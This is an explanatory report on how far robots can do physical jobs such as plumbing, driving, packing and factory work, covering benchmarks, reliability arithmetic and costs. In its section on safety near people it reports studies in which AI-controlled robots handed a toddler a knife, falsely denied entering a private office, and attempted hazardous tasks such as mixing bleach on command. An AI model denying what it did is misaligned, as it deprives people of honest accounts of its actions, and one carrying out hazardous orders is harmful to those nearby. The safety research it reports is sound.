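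General AI models might help robots handle unfamiliar situations. Some developers use one to supervise a robot foundation model and reject movements that look likely to fail. In July 2026 Anthropic found that this supervision made robots slightly worse at tasks the robot model could already do, but that the strongest general models helped with tasks the robot model could not do alone.

### Hands, touch and force

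Videos are a poor guide to what robots can do, because a company may show only the one success in a hundred attempts or arrange the scene to avoid difficulties. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) lists the difficulties to look for, and a plumber or electrician can encounter most of them in one visit.

The first obstacle is the hand. A human hand can move in about two dozen independent ways, and some robot hands can now move in as many as 27, so the number of joints is no longer the main problem. According to Newman, no robot hand yet combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability of a human one. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single fingertip, but the sensors cannot withstand heavy use, and a plumber's fingertips are exposed to grit, water and the sharp edges of cut pipe all day.

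Touch may matter less than many roboticists thought. Holson had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras and more demonstrations. Cameras would help less, though, at the back of a crowded electrical box.

Robots also have trouble controlling force, because they must react to what they sense before they do damage. Many water pipes have compression joints, which seal when a nut squeezes a soft metal ring around the pipe. The joint leaks if the plumber stops turning the nut too early, and may also leak if the plumber turns it too far and deforms the ring. A fraction of a turn can make the difference. RT-2's commands specified where the gripper should go, but not how hard it should push. A general model such as GPT-6 Astra, which Williams says pauses for seconds between movements, could not react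 in time if the nut suddenly tightened.

### Soft materials and hidden parts

Robots have more trouble handling a cable, which bends, twists and snags, than a wrench, which keeps its shape. Older robot software often relied on an explicit model of each object's shape. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* calls such models "brittle and unreliable" for towels, so Helix converts images directly into movements. A robot running Helix can find a towel's corner by tracing the edge with its thumb. This approach works well while the towel is in view, but an electrician feeding cable through a finished wall can't see most of the cable.

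Even rigid objects are hard for robots to handle when they are crowded together. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* notes that a dishwasher rack allows only centimetre-scale errors, and that the plates may be slippery and stacked differently every time. A screw thread allows much smaller errors. Newman also considers it an unsolved problem for a robot to pick out one object in a crowded scene and work out where to grasp it. A plumber working behind a bath panel may have to tell a live water pipe from a disused one that looks the same.

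### Plans, surprises and the particular house

A robot that can make each movement still has to choose the right ones in the right order. According to Newman, jobs such as plumbing a bathroom require longer plans than robots can now manage, and a surprise such as a stuck bolt would force a robot to change its plan.

Robots can already recover from small errors. When Figure's robot picks up several towels at once, it puts the extra ones back. A stuck bolt is harder, because a mechanic may try oil, heat or a longer wrench, or cut the bolt off. Each choice changes the later steps. For example, cutting the bolt off means finding a new one.

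Some of what a worker needs to know is specific to the building. A heating technician who has looked after a block of flats for ten years may know which valve shuts off which floor, and which one sticks. A new technician or a robot could ask the caretaker, but a spoken answer may leave out a lot. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, the roboticist Paxton (2026) gives the example of "put away the groceries", which does not tell a robot where the milk goes. Paxton suggests that a single demonstration could convey much more. That would help with a household chore a robot repeats every week, but a customer with a burst pipe cannot demonstrate how to repair it.

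### Strength and battery life

Machines on a fixed base or wheels can already be very strong. Boston Dynamics' Stretch appears to unload heavy boxes faster than a person can, although an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roofers and heating technicians, however, need strength at the top of a ladder or in a loft. Newman points out that wheeled robots can carry more than humanoids and are less likely to fall, but they cannot climb stairs, step over clutter or lean into a cupboard.

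Batteries create a similar choice. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours, while wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. A legged robot would need three recharges or battery changes to work an eight-hour day on a building site. If it were doing electrical work, the power to the nearest socket might be off when it needed to recharge.

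### Safety near people

Factories can keep people away from robots. BMW added safety barriers and partitions when it tested a Figure humanoid at its South Carolina plant (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). But a robot repairing a sink in someone's kitchen would have to handle a heavy wrench around the people who live there.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models, which are general AI models, in six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. In the written scenarios, the models nearly always behaved well. In the simulations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew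 or suspected that it had gone in.

The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these figures do not measure how often robots would behave this way in real homes. The results do show that a model's good answers in a chat window are weak evidence that it will control a robot safely. The false denials may matter as much for repair work as the knife, since a customer who cannot see inside a wall has to rely on the worker's account of what happened there.

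Robots may also obey people who want to cause harm. In tests with real robot arms, OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted hazardous tasks, including mixing bleach with other chemicals, 97% of the time when told to (Downing, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, 2026). Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argue in *Science Robotics* that efforts to align AI with human values are falling dangerously short in robots (GRASP Lab, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, 2026).

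### Epoch AI's five levels of readiness

Rivière and Denain reviewed demonstrations and commercial use up to February 2026 and gave each task one of five levels.

| Level | What robots have shown | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a computer, cleaning a kitchen |
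| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled places | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Proven commercial value, safely and at sufficient quality | Picking varied items in a warehouse |

Connecting cables is the task closest to an electrician's work. To pass the test, a robot would have to fit at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer, and the computer would then have to start normally. No robot had attempted the test. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of connector successfully every time, taking 27 seconds for each, but the connectors were rigid. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors on flexible cables with 99% reliability. In both cases, the ports were within easy reach, whereas the inside of a computer case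 is cramped and hard to see into, like the space behind a wall socket.

Robots had done even less furniture assembly. The test was to build an IKEA dressing table, without training on that model of table, in at most four times as long as an average person would take. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, came closest. It held wooden planks in position while a person did all the screwing, but it could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

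Robots had done much better with laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots could also fold 50 new items in a home they had not seen before. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. However, napkins are all the same shape, and a bad fold does no damage.

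Cleaning a kitchen involves three jobs: loading and starting the dishwasher, putting clean items away, and wiping the surfaces. Different robots had done parts of each, but none had done all three. Figure's robot loaded plates, bowls and glasses, added detergent and started the machine, but did not handle forks or knives. Nobody had tested how well such robots cope with dried food or a nearly full dishwasher.

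The robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Physical Intelligence's robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain do not consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work up to 20 hours a day or do chores while its owner is out. That is true of laundry, but speed matters more when a family has no running water and a one-hour repair takes five.

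Some researchers identify the main bottleneck as getting robots to apply a skill to new tasks and settings. In most demonstrations, developers had trained the robot for one task in one setting, so a robot that succeeds with one lock may fail with another.

### Trials in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published a more direct test of transfer. It put robots running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes where they had never trained and had them tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials.

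Figure also tested a version trained without Index, the company's collection of data on human behaviour, but with the same task-specific training and other conditions. That version succeeded in only 9% of trials, so the human data seems to have made most of the difference. This is encouraging for companies that hope to close the data gap with recordings of people, which are much cheaper to collect than recordings of robots.

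The result is good evidence that robots can use simple household skills in a new home. But Figure ran the test itself and had trained the robots on the same tasks elsewhere. The tasks also suit today's robots, because beds and towels are soft, easy to see and hard to damage.

### Results from November 2026

September's robot results for general AI models are already out of date. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to tie a knot and to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Soft materials are therefore less of an obstacle than they were in the summer.

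Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a similar acceleration across five older sets of tests. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, and then to 43% by late November. Performance on precision tasks also improved sharply, after no measurable progress in the year to August. But in one test with real robots, the best general model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes.

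*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then made ten attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts over ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, doing a sum on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to its destination. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

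Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November, uses tasks from real workplaces, such as making milk tea or coffee and working as a cashier. 新浪科技 (Sina Technology) reports in *具身操控双双封0！* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on the exam's manipulation tasks.

The scores of 61%, 41%, 10% and zero, which came within two weeks of each other, mostly reflect the choice of tasks. A test's average can also hide large differences between tasks, as the piano and dishwasher results show. Paxton (2026) wrote on 4 December that robotics is moving very quickly but that it is still hard to tell what works. The rate of improvement is more reliable than the scores because XDOF ran the same 16 tasks both times. None of the November results shows a robot doing a repair in a building it has not seen.

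### Why 99% reliability is not enough

A success rate that sounds high for one movement can be poor for a whole job. If a job has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job, then:

chance of finishing the job = *p*ⁿ

With 50 steps and 99% success on each, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Success on each step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
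| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.98% | 99% |

A repair can easily take fifty steps, if picking up a wrench, fitting it to a nut and making one turn count as three. A robot that completed each step correctly 99.9% of the time would still fail at about one job a week if it did four fifty-step jobs a day. A plumbing firm would then need someone ready to visit the customer and finish the work.

The formula assumes that the robot cannot correct its mistakes. If a robot with 99% success per step noticed and fixed half of its errors, it would finish 78% of the jobs instead of 61%. If it fixed nine out of ten, it would finish 95%. Plumbers don't need to make every movement correctly the first time either, because they can pick up a dropped screw in a few seconds. Some mistakes are harder to undo, such as cracking a pipe inside a wall, which can turn a small repair into a large one.

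The same arithmetic explains how robots can seem to improve suddenly. Suppose that each of Figure's household tasks had 20 steps. A success rate of 9% on the whole task would mean about 89% on each step, and 56% would mean about 97%. A gain of eight percentage points per step would have multiplied the number of finished tasks by about six. If robots reach 99.9% on the steps of a repair, they could go from failing most repairs to completing most of them within a few years or even months. But a robot that can't do one of the steps will never finish the repair, however reliable it is on the others.

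### Replacing a leaking valve under a sink

Many sinks have a small shut-off valve on the pipe that feeds the tap. Replacing one takes a plumber less than an hour if nothing goes wrong. The table divides the job into ten steps. "Outside a lab" means robots have done the step, or something close to it, in real buildings. "Not shown" means none of the reviews and tests above includes a robot doing the step or anything close to it.

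| Step | How far robots have got | Closest evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Go from the van to the kitchen | Outside a lab | Robots travel between floors in hospitals, mostly in buildings already mapped for them |
| Empty the cupboard under the sink | Outside a lab, unreliably | Robots have tidied unfamiliar homes |
| Turn off the water at the main valve | Laboratory only | Robots have turned keys in locks they probably trained on, but an old valve may be hidden and stiff |
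| Find exactly where the water escapes | Not shown | The robot would have to dry each joint, wait, and look or feel for new drops |
| Hold the old valve still and loosen its nuts | Not shown | This takes two wrenches, a lot of force and very little space |
| Pick up the replacement valve | Outside a lab | Warehouse robots pick thousands of kinds of item |
| Line up the new valve with both pipes | Laboratory only | Robots have inserted rigid connectors in plain view |
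| Start the nuts on their threads and tighten them | Not shown | Factory machines tighten nuts in fixed positions, not at the back of a cupboard |
| Restore the water, check for drips and adjust | Not shown | A slow leak may take several minutes to appear |
| Wipe up and put everything back | Outside a lab, unreliably | Robots have wiped surfaces and put items away in homes |

The customer calls a plumber mainly for the four steps that robots have not demonstrated. A robot that could do only the other six would save the plumber a little time, but the plumber would still have to come. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) likewise finds that robots can do only a small part of general repair work, even in highly controlled places.

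By contrast, a packer's job divided in the same way has few steps, and most are in plain view. Robots already pick up varied items in warehouses. In an hour-long demonstration, Figure's humanoid sorted packages on a conveyor with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but it was about four times slower than an average worker.

Changing the parts could also make the plumber's job easier for a robot. Push-fit valves, which grip a pipe without a nut, are already on sale and would remove most of the tightening. But someone still has to remove the old valve, which is often the hardest part of the job in an old house.

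## Where machines already do physical work

Replacing a valve under a sink is hard for a robot because the space is cramped and unfamiliar and much of the job depends on touch. Many other physical jobs rarely involve these difficulties. Machines already do part of the work of taxi drivers, warehouse workers and welders, and nearly all the driving at some mines, so physical jobs are not safe from automation as a general rule.

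### Robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 US metropolitan areas in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). It reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf, 2026). In California alone, its cars gave 1.53 million driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to an analysis of the state regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

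The largest Chinese robotaxi operator, Baidu's Apollo Go, was operating or testing in 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Waymo drove about 54 million kilometres in California alone that quarter. Another Chinese company, Pony.ai, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September. It and its rival WeRide were still losing money, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026).

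Robotaxis work only inside areas their operators choose. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area but only about 50 in Houston, where they served less than a tenth of the city. The areas are growing quickly. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles across five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But the company also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

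When a Waymo car's software is uncertain what to do, it can request advice from a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty in February for the company's 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies in a US Senate inquiry, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. California now has some data on this for Waymo, whose cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

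Little official data exists on how many drivers have lost work to robotaxis, partly because many ride-hailing drivers are self-employed and the government's main survey of employers leaves them out. Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the labour it saves. In February it gave 400,000 rides a week. If a human driver completes 20 rides a shift and works five shifts a week, those rides would require 4,000 drivers. Keeping Waymo's 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time workers.

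The 4,000 is not a count of lost jobs, since some passengers would otherwise have walked, driven or stayed at home. Waymo also needs people to clean, charge and repair its cars, so the total saving is smaller than it looks from these two numbers. But the new jobs may not go to the drivers Waymo replaces, since about half of its remote assistants work outside the United States.

### Lorries and mining trucks

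Driverless lorries are at a much earlier stage. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora, a leading American developer, had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous lorries by June 2026. The United States has around two million heavy-lorry drivers. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's total was about four years' work for one person.

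But production is about to grow. One freight company has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-equipped lorries, and the firm that builds them aims to be making 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

Developers of driverless lorries have started with highways, where a lorry can follow a known route for hours without meeting a pedestrian. People still have to load the goods, secure them and deal with a burst tyre. If machines took over only the long stretches between cities, some drivers might move to local routes and sleep at home. Paxton also notes that freight companies already struggle to hire drivers, so the first driverless lorries may fill vacancies instead of replacing people.

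Drivers' unions expect worse. In August 2026 California issued its first permits to test autonomous heavy lorries, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Companies must test with a safety driver on board before they can get a permit to run lorries without one. The dispute shows how much protection depends on politics. Lorry drivers need a special licence, but that did not stop California from creating a process to permit driverless lorries.

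Mining trucks are much further ahead. Rivière and Denain report that Caterpillar and Komatsu have supplied thousands of autonomous trucks, which work continuously with little human oversight. A mine owner controls the roads, can keep other people off them and sends the trucks between the same few places. Rio Tinto supervises trucks in north-western Australia from an office in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Automating the trucks means fewer people have to work in a dangerous place, but mining towns lose driving jobs.

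### Warehouses

Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, though most have limited autonomy. Many only carry things. Proteus, for example, moves up to 400 kilograms across a single floor at about walking pace.

Vulcan, a fixed arm, does some of the handling by picking items from storage and putting others away. It adjusts its grip for anything from a book to a bag of sweets. Rivière and Denain found that it works at close to human speed and signals for help when it cannot handle an item. But it reaches only a small area and works in a zone that people do not enter. Companies such as Gap also use Boston Dynamics' Stretch to unload boxes from containers.

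Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that handles 3,000 items in a shift would need help about 30 times at 99% but only three times at 99.9%, so one person could look after many more robots at the higher rate.

People still do much of the picking and sorting, and they deal with damaged or unusual goods. In *Estimating the Task Content of Work*, Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi (2025) estimated that the activities most exposed to automation take up the time of about 380,000 full-time workers, or 17% of the US warehouse and logistics workforce they studied. They inferred exposure from news coverage of automation, so the figure doesn't measure jobs lost.

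Warehouse automation may reduce hiring before it leads to layoffs. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that, according to internal documents, Amazon could avoid more than 160,000 hires in the United States by 2027. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture of its plans.

Robots have also changed how warehouse workers get hurt. Gordon Burtch of Boston University and colleagues found that robots in Amazon's warehouses reduced severe injuries by about 40% but increased less serious ones by about 77%. A likely reason is that robots do more of the lifting and walking, while people stand in one place and repeat the same movements faster.

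### Factories

Factories around the world use more than four million conventional robots, mostly arms that repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint on every car body.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used German employment records to study how robots affected factory workers. Robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, but growth in service jobs made up for the loss. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employers, often in new roles. The losses fell mainly on young people, who found fewer manufacturing jobs to enter.

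Factory robots seem to have made work safer. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) found that US areas where robot use was one standard deviation higher had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. The same areas had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol, which may reflect the loss of good factory jobs.

Carmakers are testing humanoids on jobs that conventional robot arms do badly, such as sorting parts of many shapes. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robot moves components from containers into trolleys. A BMW manager said such robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Mercedes is testing humanoids for similar work. In October 2026, Audi announced a trial of a wheeled robot in a production laboratory, but it published no speed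 or error rate.

*Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) gives figures from Zhaofeng, a Chinese parts maker where 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics load small parts into machines. Each humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker and 10 to 15 for the factory's fixed arms on some operations. Zhaofeng uses the humanoids anyway because some orders are for only 250 to 300 sets of parts, and frequent changes make fixed equipment less practical. Its chairman expects humanoids to need a cycle of about 15 seconds before they spread widely, and thinks they could reach that speed within a year.

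The companies claim a 98% success rate. At that rate, each robot would fail about once every half hour, and a line of 15 would have a failure about every two minutes. If each failure needed a person to fix it, the factory would still need someone on hand all day.

Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that humanoid robots can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less. General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs.

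### Building sites and farms

Robots on building sites do single steps of a job. The table gives some examples, along with machines that do the same on farms.

| Machine | What it does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Layout printer | Marks the positions of walls and pipes on a floor | Check the plan and build from the marks |
| Survey drone | Photographs and measures a site | Decide what needs correcting |
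| Bricklaying machine | Lays bricks or blocks in long, regular walls | Supply materials, finish joints and build awkward corners |
| Drywall finishing robot | Sprays filler over joints and sands it | Cut and hang the boards |
| Ceiling-drilling robot | Drills holes for pipe and cable supports | Fit the supports, pipes and cables |
| Combine harvester | Cuts grain and separates it from the stalks | Drive or supervise, and take the grain away |
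| Milking robot | Cleans the udder, attaches the cups and milks the cow | Look after the herd and the machine |

The layout printer and the drilling robot do work that electricians and plumbers would otherwise do, although people still make the connections. Drilling overhead is hard on the shoulders, so many electricians may be happy to give it up.

Construction robots have probably replaced few people so far. Rivière and Denain note that construction productivity has barely grown in decades and that the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled workers. If machines had taken over much of the work, each remaining builder would produce much more.

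On farms, machines have replaced many workers, often because growers changed the crop to suit the machine. California's tomato growers could not use mechanical harvesters in the 1950s because the machines crushed the fruit. Researchers at the University of California bred a firmer tomato that ripened all at once, so a machine could harvest a field in a single pass. By the end of the 1960s, machines picked nearly all of the state's tomatoes for canning and sauce. Langdon Winner wrote in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry by the late 1970s.

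Strawberries are still difficult for machines to pick. They bruise easily and are often hidden under leaves. They also ripen at different times, so a picker has to take only the ripe ones and return to the same plants for weeks.

### What the automated jobs have in common

Machines have been most successful where the owner can arrange the site to suit them, as in warehouses, mines and car plants. A milking robot works because the cow walks into a stall that holds her in roughly the right position, which makes a difficult handling problem manageable.

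Driving is different because robotaxis share streets with other people. But most of a driver's work is travel, and a car can usually handle uncertainty by slowing down and leaving more space.

Machines can also handle objects well if one narrow step repeats often enough. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and that 99% met the required quality. A family's laundry contains far fewer items but many more kinds, and no company yet sells a robot that folds all of it reliably.

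These conditions predict automation better than job titles do. A cleaner's work suits a machine in the long corridors of an airport but mostly doesn't in the bedrooms of private homes.

### Building bathrooms in a factory

A site owner can sometimes avoid the need for a dexterous robot. Hotels, hospitals and student residences often have hundreds of nearly identical bathrooms. A builder can order these as finished units, known as pods, from a factory instead of sending plumbers, electricians and tilers into each room. Factory workers install the pipes, wiring, tiles and fittings while the building is going up. A crane then lifts each pod into place, and tradespeople connect it to the building's water, drains and electricity.

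Manufacturers can do the same with wiring by cutting cables to length and fitting plugs to the ends, so an electrician on site only has to join the sections. Data-centre builders also buy power and cooling equipment in factory-assembled units, which reduces electricians' work on each site.

Suppose a hotel has 200 bathrooms and each normally takes a plumber 20 hours. If a prefabricated bathroom pod takes eight hours of plumbing in the factory and two on site, total plumbing time falls from 4,000 hours to 2,000, and time on site falls from 4,000 to 400. The figures are hypothetical, but pods could threaten site plumbers' jobs in this way even without robots. Factory plumbing is also easier to automate, because every pod passes through the same workstations.

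The effect on the whole trade would be smaller:

share of the trade's hours saved = share spent on new buildings × share of that work suitable for modules × share of those hours saved

If plumbers spent 40% of their time on new buildings, half of that work suited modules, and modules cut the hours for it by half, the trade would lose 10% of its work. Under much less favourable assumptions, with 60% of time spent on new buildings, 80% of that work suited to modules and a 75% cut in hours, it would lose 36%. Cheaper construction could restore some of this work by allowing developers to put up more buildings.

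A finished bathroom module takes up a lot of space on a lorry, and the architect has to settle the design early, because moving a pipe later can mean changing every module. Modular construction suits a 200-room hotel far better than a single house on a sloping plot.

Prefabrication threatens repair work much less than new construction. A typical American home is about 40 years old, and no factory can replace the pipes inside its walls. Even if every new building used prefabricated modules starting in 2027, plumbers would spend decades repairing older buildings. Standard pods might eventually make repairs easier for robots, since a robot trained on one pod could find the valve in thousands of others.

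For someone starting out, the kind of work matters as much as the trade. Apprentices often learn by repeating simple tasks in new buildings, and prefabricated modules remove that work first. A newly qualified plumber or electrician would be less exposed if their apprenticeship included fault-finding and repairs in older buildings.

### Ten physical jobs

The table describes machines in commercial use or trials in 2026.

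| Job | What machines do now | Main obstacle to doing more |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Carry passengers in parts of some cities, haul ore and move some highway freight | Unusual road conditions, new areas, and loading and unloading |
| Packer | Pick, carry and sort many kinds of goods in warehouses | Mixed, fragile or tangled items, and frequent changes of product |
| Cleaner | Vacuum and scrub open floors | Clutter, bathrooms and varied objects; robots fail about 88% of household tasks, Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports |
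| Cook | Grill meat and stir pans after people have prepared the ingredients | Chopping varied food, learning new recipes and working around other cooks |
| Roofer | Photograph roofs by drone; machines that lay shingles are at the prototype stage | Slopes, weather, and chimneys and edges that differ from roof to roof |
| Electrician | Mark floors and drill ceilings in some large new buildings | Pulling flexible cable through hidden spaces and finding faults safely |
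| Plumber | Inspect drains with cameras; factories fit pipes into bathroom pods | Force and touch in cramped places, and old pipes that no plan shows |
| Mechanic | Read fault codes; a few workshops are trying robots that change tyres | Seized bolts, hidden parts and many different models of car |
| Care worker | Carry supplies in hospitals and move passengers in self-driving wheelchairs at an airport | Lifting and washing frail people safely, and earning their trust |
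| Farm worker | Harvest grain, steer tractors and milk cows | Picking soft fruit that hides under leaves and ripens unevenly |

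## When a robot costs less than a worker

The humanoids at Zhaofeng's factory take more than twice as long per part as a skilled worker, but the company uses them because its orders change too often for fixed machines. Most employers simply compare costs. A task is cost-competitive for a robot if using the robot, including installation and supervision, costs no more than having a human worker do it. Today's robots can do a large share of physical work in at least some settings, but very little of that work is cost-competitive.

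### What robots can do, and what they can do cheaply

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?*, by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, measures both for about 19,000 tasks in about 900 US occupations. It defines a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes driverless cars as well as arms and humanoids. Each task gets one of four ratings based on where robots can do it today. The examples come from 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*.

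| Where robots can do the task | Example of such a place |
|---|---|
| Nowhere yet | |
| Only in places designed for robots | A factory assembly line |
| In fairly orderly places | A warehouse |
| In unstructured places | A public road |

The researchers then weighted the tasks by how long workers spend on them and how many people hold each job. Physical tasks take up 46% of US working hours, and robots can do 74% of that work in at least one kind of place. That comes to 34% of all working hours.

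The 34% combines the work that many different machines can do, most of it only in limited settings, so it can be this high even though robots cannot load a dishwasher. A robot that tightens nuts on an assembly line adds to the total even if it could not do the same job under a sink.

Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, but nursing and general repair are not, because robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled places. The most exposed workers are more likely to be men, to have less education and to earn less. Sartor and colleagues found much the same pattern with their index of robot capabilities.

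The remaining 12% of working hours go to physical work that robots cannot do anywhere, equal to the hours of about 19 million employees. Construction, mining, installation, maintenance and repair employ only 12.5 million people, so at least a third of this work must be outside the trades, in jobs such as nursing. Adding language models to robots raises the exposed share to about 80% of working time. The rest is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack.

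*ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026) estimates the yearly cost of using robots to do as much work as a person, including purchase, installation, maintenance, power and supervision. Robots were cheaper for only 0.3% of job tasks, measured by working time. That is about as much work as 470,000 employees do, which is fewer people than the 560,000 who work as hand packers in the United States.

Packing is one of the jobs where robots can compete on cost, and 최 reports that they can do 97% of its tasks. Welding is much further from that point, although robots have welded car bodies for decades. A robot with cameras and AI can make the weld, but a welder also lines up heavy parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Mike Rowe was right that nobody is "coming for the welders" yet, but this is partly because of the price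 of the machines.

The 0.3% counts only work that people still do. Most manufacturers have already switched to robots for tasks where robots became cheaper long ago, such as spot welding car bodies, so the figure excludes that work. It measures how much more work employers could profitably automate now and is a poor guide to how much has already been automated.

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to analyse the jobs and to estimate working time, robots' abilities and costs. In some cases Claude inferred that robots could do a task from evidence about a similar one. Lyu and Thompson's test showed that AI raters' rankings are more reliable than their percentages, so the finding that driving is more exposed than nursing is probably right, but the 34% could be far off. The 0.3% is even less reliable because it depends on estimates of cost as well as ability, though even ten times that figure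 would be only 3% of working time.

### The parts of a robot's hourly cost

Published estimates of a humanoid robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, a commentary written with a venture investor, Minevich (2026) explains that the estimates count different things. The $2 figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12. The figures above $35 come from early deployments in which robots worked few hours and needed a lot of supervision.

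A fair comparison with a worker has to include everything the employer pays for, and then allow for how much the robot gets done:

cost per worker-hour replaced = lifetime cost of purchase, installation, upkeep and supervision ÷ (hours worked × speed relative to a person)

Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid robot Digit, had to publish its prices when it prepared to list its shares. A customer who buys a Digit pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to The Robot Report. Over the robot's expected life of five years, the total is $400,000, or $80,000 a year. Agility compares this with a warehouse worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits.

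The table shows the formula's results at these prices for a robot that works 50 weeks a year. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one person, so the second row assumes that Digit works at half a person's speed. The last row adds one supervisor, also paid $30.50 an hour, for every ten robots.

| | 40 hours a week | 80 hours a week | 120 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
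| As fast as a person | $40 | $20 | $13 |
| Half as fast | $80 | $40 | $27 |
| Half as fast, with a supervisor | $86 | $46 | $33 |

If Digit works as fast as a person, it becomes cheaper than the worker once it runs about 52 hours a week. If it works at half that speed and needs a supervisor, it costs more than the worker even when it runs 20 hours a day, six days a week. Agility has not published how many boxes Digit moves in an hour, so outsiders cannot tell which row is most accurate.

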